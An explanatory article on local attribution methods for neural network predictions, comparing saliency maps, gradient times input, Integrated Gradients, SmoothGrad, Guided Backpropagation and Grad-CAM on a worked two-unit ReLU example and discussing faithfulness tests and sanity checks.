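# Local attribution methods for explaining neural network predictions: saliency maps, linearisation and Lipschitz bounds

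## What explaining a single prediction means

Local attribution methods are mathematical tools for explaining why a trained neural network gave a particular output for one input, such as why an image classifier labelled a photograph "cat" or why a credit model turned down an applicant. Most of them produce an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each part of the input, or each example in the training data, contributed to that output. Most of these methods were developed after 2012, when deep neural networks overtook older techniques at recognising images and proved very hard to inspect.

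People want such explanations for practical and legal reasons. Hegazy's *Deep Learning Interpretability* recounts the case of a skin-cancer classifier that matched dermatologists' accuracy but had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because clinicians tend to measure the lesions that worry them. The accuracy figure did not reveal this. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A general account of how the model treats applicants would not be enough, since the notice concerns one person's application.

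### Layers, logits and gradients

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a number called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The results become the input of the next layer. Without the nonlinear functions, each output of the network would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and each input's contribution would be its value times its weight.

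Training sets the weights and biases. An algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts these numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million weights and biases.

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. Explanations usually target the logit of one class. The logit is easier to interpret than the probability, which can fall just because another class's logit rose.

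A gradient is a list of slopes, and two gradients matter here. The gradient with respect to the inputs holds the weights fixed and has one entry per input number, which measures how fast the logit changes as that number rises slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528 entries. The gradient with respect to the weights holds the input fixed and has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the same logit would change if that weight were slightly higher. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods that score input features and methods that score training examples rely on largely the same techniques. Gradient-based methods that score input features differentiate with respect to the inputs, while those that score training examples differentiate with respect to the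 weights.

### The two-unit network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Hidden unit 1 has weights (1, 1) and bias 0. Hidden unit 2 has weights (1, 1) and bias -1. The output layer multiplies the first unit's value by 1 and the second's by -1 and adds them, with no ReLU of its own:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

At the input (1, 1), unit 1 gives ReLU(2) = 2 and unit 2 gives ReLU(1) = 1, so f(1, 1) = 2 - 1 = 1.

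Only the sum s = x1 + x2 matters to the output. There are three stretches:

- If s is at most 0, both units give 0 and so does the network.
- If s lies between 0 and 1, unit 1 gives s, unit 2 still gives 0, and the output is s.
- If s is above 1, unit 1 gives s and unit 2 gives s - 1. The output is s - (s - 1) = 1, whatever s is.

So the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, which is usually called saturation. The point (1, 1), where s = 2, is well inside the flat region, and moving to (0.9, 1.2) still gives 2.1 - 1.1 = 1.

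The example is adapted from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which used a saturating network at the same input to expose a weakness in existing attribution methods. Their network has a single hidden unit and computes 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2). It agrees with the two-unit network wherever x1 + x2 is at least 0 and differs below that. At (-1, 0), for example, it gives -1 and the two-unit network gives 0.

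### Three local questions and a global one

A local explanation describes what a network does on one input or in a small region around it. People use the term to ask for at least three different things.

Explaining a single prediction means finding which parts of the input mattered to it. The crudest way is to cover part of the input and run the network again. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes how Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a small grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the score depended very strongly on the dog's face. This method takes hundreds of runs for a single image, and the grey square is an arbitrary choice, since a blur or a circle could be used instead. Saliency maps, which show an attribution over the pixels as an image, often come from a gradient instead, which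 takes one backward pass through the network.

One way to explain a prediction is to identify the training examples it depends on. The direct test is to delete one example, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. Testing every example this way requires one retraining per example, which is infeasible for a large network. The tangent kernel, which compares the weight gradients on two inputs, is one way to avoid this retraining.

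One question about a prediction is how far the output can move if the input moves a little. Testing nearby inputs cannot settle this, because infinitely many always remain untried. The answer requires a proof, usually of a Lipschitz constant, which is a cap on the change in output per unit of change in input.

The global question is what algorithm the weights implement on all inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes why a model made a particular decision from how it solves a general class of problems. Mechanistic interpretability mostly pursues the second question by trying to reverse-engineer the network's internals.

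A global explanation of the two-unit network is that it adds the inputs and clips the total to the range from 0 to 1. A local explanation at (1, 1) would be that small changes to the inputs don't affect the output. That is false at (0.3, 0.4), where the output is 0.7 and changes with the sum of the inputs. A correct local explanation can therefore mislead anyone who applies it to another input.

Nobody can read 25 million weights the way one can read these few. Opinion is diverging on whether the global question can be answered for large models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, has shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, draws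 on studies at the company Goodfire to argue, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this holds, researchers must still work out how those neurons combine, and meanwhile the applicant who was refused a loan needs an explanation of one decision.

### Sensitivity and attribution

Asking which parts of an input count can mean asking about sensitivity or about attribution, and people often use methods built for one to measure the other. Sensitivity is the slope at a point, which describes how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Attribution, in the strict sense, divides the output into shares, each being the amount due to one feature. A raw gradient map measures sensitivity, though people commonly list it among attribution methods.

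Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums placed in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so a spare dollar should go into the second. Now let the investor have put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The capital comes to $115,000, of which the first investment accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000. By slope the second matters nearly ten times as much as the first; by share the first matters more than ten times as much as the second. Neither ranking is wrong. (Ancona and colleagues call the slopes "local" and the shares "global" attributions, a usage that has nothing to do with explaining one input as against all of them.)

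In a linear model, an input's share of the output is easy to calculate, since it is the slope times the amount. This calculation can fail in a nonlinear network. At (1, 1) the two-unit network is flat, so its sensitivity to either input is zero. Yet its output is 1 there and 0 at (0, 0), so the inputs must have contributed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function that flattens in the same way to argue that a gradient cannot serve as an attribution. They require that if two inputs differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature should get a nonzero score. Sensitivity can also be high where there is little output to attribute. At (0.01, 0.01), a small change in either input changes the two-unit network's output by the same amount, but the total output to divide between the inputs is only 0.02.

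Shares also need a baseline, which is a reference input, such as a black image, that the method compares with the actual input. Changing the baseline can change the shares even when the function and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function x1·x2 at (1, 1), where it equals 1. If the baseline is (0, 0), both inputs have changed, and changing either one alone would leave the product at 0, so a symmetrical method gives each input 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0), only x2 has changed, so it gets the full 1. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions and that a study should report its choices together with its scores.

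### Faithfulness and why it is hard to test

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network does, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two, since an explanation can easily have one without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

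We cannot check an explanation against what the network actually relied on, because nobody has a record of that. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that if people understood the network well enough to produce one by inspection, they would not need the explanation. Labels from human annotators cannot fill the gap, because they record what a person would have relied on. For example, a saliency map that highlights the ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion would have been correct for the classifier in Hegazy's story, which relied on the ruler, even though the map looks like the product of a broken method.

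Measuring whether explanations help their users does not establish that they reflect how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions.

Ancona and colleagues compared attribution maps for a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, one method produced a tidy map that marked the empty middle of the digit, a sensible clue, and another produced a more scattered map. They deleted pixels one at a time in the order each map gave. Deleting the scattered map's pixels had the larger effect on the score at first, but after about 20 deletions the tidy map's pixels had the larger effect. A viewer's preference for the tidy map would therefore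 not have predicted the first result, and neither map did better throughout.

Lacking the true reasons, researchers fall back on indirect tests. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions underneath them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently would then be unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that jump about between near-identical inputs would then be suspect.
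- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Only then can a heat map tell the whole story.

All three assumptions are questionable. On inputs that are never negative, the two-unit network and the one-hidden-unit network of Shrikumar and colleagues give identical outputs, but one subtracts an excess from a running total and the other subtracts a shortfall from 1. The first assumption doesn't specify whether "reasoning" means the function or the steps, so it leaves open whether the two networks use the same reasoning. The third assumption is false for the two-unit network, because the effect of x2 depends on the value of x1.

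Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the network loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Because it is so easy to show that a method is unfaithful, they would rather measure how faithful it is for a given model and task, or in a given region of inputs.

A graded measure still has to measure something definite. Shanklin and colleagues show that for any two of three established tests of faithfulness, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the tests rank in opposite order. In their view, the tests measure different quantities rather than one quantity badly. An explanation that only names a feature doesn't specify the feature's role, and each test checks for a different role. For example, the explanation "x1" for the two-unit network's output at (1, 1) is true if it means that x1 is enough to produce the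 output, because f(1, 0) = 1, but false if it means that the output requires x1, because f(0, 1) = 1 as well.

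## An image classifier explained by its gradient

Gradient maps became a common way to explain image classifiers after *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) displayed the gradient of a class score as a picture. The classifier was a convolutional network, whose early layers slide small grids of weights across the image and so respond to the same pattern at every position. It had five such layers followed by ordinary ones. It was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on validation images its top prediction was wrong 39.7% of the time and its top five missed the correct class 17.7% of the time.

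If a class score were a linear function of the image, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each slope and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel:

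M(i, j) = max over colours c of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|

Here S is the logit of the class and I(i, j, c) is the intensity of colour c at row i and column j. The final map is the average of the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the picture.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the brightest pixels in their saliency maps to lie on the object, and they entered the maps in a 2013 contest for drawing boxes around objects. They used the brightest 5% of pixels as a colour sample of the object and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background, and a segmentation program used these samples to outline the object. With five guesses per image, the error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This is respectable for a network trained only on class labels, but it is weak evidence that the maps are faithful. The segmentation program contributed to the result, and a network may rely on something outside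 the object, as the skin-cancer classifier relied on the ruler.

The raw map also has known defects. It is near zero where the output is saturated, it looks speckled, and it looks much the same whichever class it is computed for. Ancona and colleagues note that taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Most later methods try to fix one of these defects.

### Gradient times input

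The simplest change is to multiply each slope by the value of the input:

score of x_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found in *Not Just A Black Box* that multiplying the gradient by the input improved the maps substantially. The product is an input's exact share of the output in a linear model, but in a nonlinear one it only estimates how much the output would fall if x_i went to zero, assuming that the slope stays constant.

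That assumption fails for the two-unit network at (1, 1), where the output is saturated. The units' slopes of 1 and -1 cancel, so the gradient is (0, 0). Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives (0, 0), so the attributions don't account for the output of 1.

The scores can also jump after a small change in the input. Shrikumar et al. (2017) consider a unit that computes ReLU(x - 10). Just below x = 10, gradient times input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.01, it gives x a score of 10.01 and the bias a score of -10, although the output has risen by only 0.01.

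When the gradient is multiplied by the image, a pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the map can never highlight the ball. They add that some of the sharpness people like in these maps may come from the photograph, because multiplying by the image puts its sharp edges into the map.

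Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG. In their example, gradient times input missed the GATA pattern, while their own method, DeepLIFT, marked both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value on a baseline input, so it can give credit even where the gradient is zero.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

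Integrated Gradients also uses a baseline, but it works with true slopes. The definition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* is to draw a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x, average the slope for each feature along that line, and multiply by how far the feature moved:

IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x - x')) dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the two-unit network with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each point on the line is (α, α), and its coordinates sum to 2α. The slope for each feature is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by each feature's change of 1 gives scores of (0.5, 0.5).

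These scores add up to the output, and the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that they always will. Let g(α) = f(x' + α(x - x')) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = f(x') and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i - x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x - x'))

By the fundamental theorem, the integral of g' from 0 to 1 is g(1) - g(0). Integrating the right-hand side one term at a time gives the IG scores. Therefore

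Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')

which is completeness. ReLU networks have kinks where the slope is undefined, but a straight line normally crosses only finitely many of them. Because f is continuous, the changes between kinks still add up to the total.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the slope at evenly spaced points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%, and recommends using completeness as a check. With five points on the two-unit network (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the slope is 1 at two of them, so each score is 0.4 and the total is 0.8. This total is 0.2 too low, which shows that five points are too few.

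The paper claims several other properties for the method:

- **Sensitivity.** The method meets the requirement that plain gradients fail, because completeness guarantees a nonzero score for a feature whose change alone alters the output. A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks with the same output on every input get the same scores, however their units are arranged.
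- **Linearity.** If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, so it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" demonstrates this with ReLU(ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2)), which are equal for all inputs. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, -0.5) for the first and (2, -1) for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, -0.5) for both. Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to explain, since someone interested in the steps inside the network might want different explanations for different steps.

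The paper also argues that Integrated Gradients is in some sense unique. It cites an economics theorem on sharing the cost of a joint project to show that only methods that integrate slopes along a path have invariance, linearity, completeness and the second half of sensitivity. It then proves that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. It concedes that some methods that average over several paths also meet these conditions. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can change gives each input 1/2. The paper calls a preference between these "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original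 uniqueness claims. It proves four replacements, each of which singles out the method within a stated class.

The paper relies on axioms rather than removal tests, which delete pixels and measure the change in score, because deleting pixels can produce unnatural images, and the unnaturalness alone can lower the score. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that completeness is a single equation with one unknown per feature, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. They warn that even an explanation that satisfies all the axioms may not be useful. Completeness and linearity are also premises of a later impossibility theorem about attribution methods.

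The method has nonetheless helped find a bug in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms had identical scores even though their neighbours differed. The researchers traced this to an architecture that did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

### Choosing the baseline

Completeness requires the scores to sum to f(x) - f(x'), so changing the baseline x' can change the sum. For example, the two-unit network outputs 1 at both (1, 0) and (1, 1). If (1, 0) is the baseline, the scores at (1, 1) sum to 0, and each score is 0.

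*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide the network's output among the inputs. Different baselines that meet this condition can give different shares. The two-unit network outputs 0 at both (0, 0) and (-1, 0). The baseline (0, 0) gave x1 and x2 equal shares. On the line from (-1, 0) to (1, 1), the sum x1 + x2 runs from -1 to 2 and lies between 0 and 1 for a third of the way, so the scores are 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 for x1 and 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 for x2.

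The usual baseline for images is black. A black pixel then gets an attribution of exactly zero, because it matches the baseline, so the black ball does not show up in the map. According to the paper, the baseline should also contain no signal. Tiny, carefully designed changes could bring the "elephant" score of a microscope picture to zero, but if that picture were the baseline, traces of the microscope would show up in the map. An image of random noise has no signal either. The paper lists possibly cleaner edges as an advantage of black, though this concerns how the map looks rather than what the network does.

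Other kinds of data need other baselines. For a DNA sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues used many shuffled copies as baselines and averaged the resulting scores. Shuffling keeps the mix of letters but destroys the patterns. Sarpong and Commey list the average of the data, samples from the training set and blurred images among the common choices. Each baseline gives a different comparison, so a developer has to decide what to compare the input with before computing the scores.

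### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps look speckled, which could reflect the network's actual behaviour or be an artefact of the method. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates with very small changes to the image. They moved one image gradually towards a slightly noisy copy that looks identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel varied widely relative to the largest gradient value in the image.

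Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On Inception v3, a standard image classifier, noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and adding copies beyond about 50 made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, including those for 200 randomly chosen images, because there were no true explanations to compare them with.

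At (1, 1), adding noise with standard deviation 0.5 to each input of the two-unit network gives the sum x1 + x2 a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. The slope is 1 if the sum falls between 0 and 1, which happens with probability 0.076, and 0 otherwise. With many noisy copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives about (0.076, 0.076). Each input would get 0.0002 with noise of 0.2, 0.16 with noise of 1, and 0.12 with noise of 2. SmoothGrad escapes saturation only when the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function, and its definition provides no way to decide which of these values is right.

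Large noise can also push input values outside their valid range, for example by making pixels brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that this happens in up to about 12.6% of noisy copies, and that the network's slopes at these invalid points add further noise to the map. If the inputs of the two-unit network had to lie between 0 and 1, more than three quarters of the noisy copies in the example above would be invalid.

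### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided Backpropagation produces sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation carries a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active on the forward pass. Deconvolution, an older method by Zeiler and Fergus, carries back only positive signals, whether or not the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), applies both conditions. They had built a network without max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Deconvolution needs a record of where those values were, and without it failed to produce recognisable images for the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues state that their method does not compute a true gradient.

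In the two-unit network at (1, 1), both units are active. The signal reaching unit 1 is 1, which passes, and the signal reaching unit 2 is -1, which the rule discards. The scores are therefore (1, 1), the gradient of unit 1 alone. The same function can be written as 1 - ReLU(1 - ReLU(x1 + x2)). At (1, 1) the outer ReLU in this version receives 1 - 2 = -1 and is inactive, so nothing passes and the scores are (0, 0). The method therefore violates implementation invariance. It can also miss inputs that count against a class, because it discards negative signals. A sharp map may not depend on what the network learned, and researchers later tested for this dependence by randomising the weights.

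Grad-CAM addresses a different complaint. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture whether one asks about "cat" or "dog". Their method stops at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid, A_k, records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. The method averages the slope of the class score y over each grid to get one weight for it, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part:

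α_k = average over positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k × A_k(i, j))

The map for "cat" then covers the cat. It has only 14 by 14 cells for the classifier VGG-16, so it can show that the cat mattered but not that the stripes did. To recover the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply it by the Guided Backpropagation picture, but the result also has that method's faults. When they used each method with VGG-16 to draw boxes around objects, the error with one guess per image was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM cannot produce a map for the two-unit network because that network has no spatial layout.

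### LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation

Three other methods often appear beside these. LIME runs the network on altered copies of the input and fits a simple surrogate model, usually a linear one, to the results. If all the copies fall in a flat region, LIME will miss a saturated feature just as the gradient does. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. It switches features from the baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. An image has too many orders to try them all, so programs approximate the average. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. Ancona and colleagues prove that its standard rule reduces to gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

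### Matching the scores to questions

The two-unit network gets four different pairs of scores at the same input, and each pair fits a different question.

| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Question the scores fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input; layer-wise relevance propagation | (0, 0) | How much would the output fall if this input went to zero and the slope stayed constant? |
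| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | (0.076, 0.076) | How steep is the function on average around this point? |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | How much of the rise from the baseline belongs to this input, if all inputs move together? |
| SHAP from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | How much does switching this input on add, averaged over all orders? |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 1) | Which inputs excite the units that push the output up? |

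An engineer who wants to know whether sensor noise could disturb the output should use the gradient, which is zero here because small noise does not change the output. Someone dividing credit for the output among the inputs needs Integrated Gradients or SHAP. Their score of 0.5 for x1 does not mean that removing x1 would halve the output, since f(0, 1) is still 1. The Guided Backpropagation scores add up to 2, twice the output, so they cannot be shares of it. They are better suited to visualising what activates a unit, as Springenberg and colleagues used them.

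### Smooth maps and faithful maps

ReLU networks tend to give speckled maps because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. In the two-unit network, the gradient drops from (1, 1) to (0, 0) as x1 + x2 passes 1. A large network has many such jumps, and neighbouring pixels can fall on different sides of them. Smoothing removes the speckle, but the map then describes an average over many points instead of the input itself.

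To measure the effect of smoothing, Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two copies of ResNet-50 on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared their saliency maps for the same test images. For raw gradients, the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map had an overlap of 0.061, where 1 would mean identical sets. Smoothing with noise of 15% of the pixel range raised the overlap to 0.122, an increase from fewer than 60 shared pixels out of 500 to roughly 110. For Integrated Gradients, the overlap rose from 0.085 to 0.163.

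Ye and Farnia also proved two upper bounds. The bound on how much a map can depend on the training sample shrinks as σ grows, while the bound on the distance between the smoothed and raw maps grows in proportion to σ. Results on two image datasets followed both trends. Ye and Farnia suggest using less smoothing to debug a single misclassification and more to look for patterns in the data.

Their "fidelity" means closeness to the unsmoothed map, which is narrower than faithfulness to the network. The raw gradient has perfect fidelity by definition, even at (1, 1) in the two-unit network, where it gives the inputs no credit for the output of 1. Stability also differs from faithfulness, because two networks trained on different data may really rely on different pixels, and faithful maps would then differ too.

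To find where the speckle comes from, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured each map's "expected frequency", the average fineness of its detail, which is high for speckle and low for broad blobs. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends, using the smooth substitute (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows. On three image datasets, the expected frequency rose on average with β. For one small convolutional network, it was 0.390 with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with a smooth version, in the paper's scaled units. This supports the view that much of the speckle is a real property of ReLU networks.

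The "explanation gap" estimates how far a method departs from the network. It is the difference in expected frequency between the method's map and the raw gradient. On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. On the smooth network the gap was only 0.005, because there was little speckle to remove. Integrated Gradients had a gap of 0.007 on the ReLU network and did not make the map smoother. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the largest gap of the methods compared, 0.130 against 0.017 for SmoothGrad.

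Smooth activations therefore give cleaner maps without any smoothing afterwards, but developers have to choose them before training, and the maps then explain a different network. The gap is also a crude measure of faithfulness because it compares one number per map and ignores position. A method that moved every highlight to the wrong side of the picture could still have a gap of zero.

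## Testing whether saliency maps depend on what the network learned

A saliency map that explains what a network learned should look different for a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests, neither of which requires knowing how the network actually reaches its predictions. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on wrong labels. In both, the tester makes a saliency map of the same image for the original network and the altered one, then measures how similar the two maps are.

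### Randomising weights and labels

In the main version of the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with small random numbers. They then moved down the network layer by layer, making a new map at each step, until no trained weights remained. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

The label test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Training continued until the network got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing.

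For photographs, they used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, each trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On the digits these networks reached 99.2% and 98.7% accuracy. Three kinds of measure compared the maps:

- Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels by score in each map and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues computed it with the signs of the scores and again with absolute values.
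- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, spread and pattern of the scores in small matching patches.
- The third measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

To check the scale, they compared maps for 50 photographs with random noise. Every average similarity was within 0.005 of zero.

### Which maps changed

Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM maps also changed, and their highlighted areas became more disconnected when the labels were shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing, although the Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 were about as stable, measured by SSIM, as those of the methods that failed.

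The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (its product with Grad-CAM) barely changed as the weights became random. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps with trained and with entirely random weights. Its maps did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

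Part of this result came from a programming error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were also randomised. The paper's own maps still didn't change when only the last layer was randomised, so the method does fail to reflect the top of the network, though not the whole network. The X-ray comparison may have the same error, since it also used random early layers.

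For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the map values. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values with those of the original map stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the maps no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the class and which against it.

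The outline comes from the image itself, because both methods multiply slopes by input values. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had treated the similarity as evidence against such methods. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero whatever the weights are. If two maps are both zero at the same half of their pixels, their rank correlation is above 0.8 even when their other scores are random positive numbers.

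When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation of the absolute values fell to about 0.4 after the output layer was randomised. Multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors gives two results with almost the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining similarity comes from the image and not the network. They concluded only that the experiment had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy. The full study by Adebayo and colleagues then reported correlations for both signed and absolute values.

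Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the input by leaving that step out. On an Inception network, this nearly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. They also tested BERT, a language model, on judging whether film reviews were positive. Its Integrated Gradients scores changed as soon as they randomised the top layer, even with the multiplication. Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and adding up their positive and negative scores cancels most of the input's own pattern.

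### The two-unit network with a different weight

The two-unit network shows how a map can ignore a weight. Its output layer multiplies the second hidden unit by -1. Changing this weight to -3 gives

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) - 3 × ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

At (1, 1) the output falls from 1 to 2 - 3 = -1. Both hidden units are active, so the slope for each input is now 1 - 3 = -2. A small increase in either input, which previously had no effect, now lowers the output.

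| Method | Scores at (1, 1), weight -1 | Scores at (1, 1), weight -3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (-2, -2) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (-2, -2) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (-0.5, -0.5) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signal that reaches the second unit, so its map is the same whether that signal is -1, -3 or -300. Integrated Gradients does respond, because the slope along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 1 for the first half and -2 for the second, which averages -0.5. Plotting absolute values would hide the change in this map, because only the signs have flipped.

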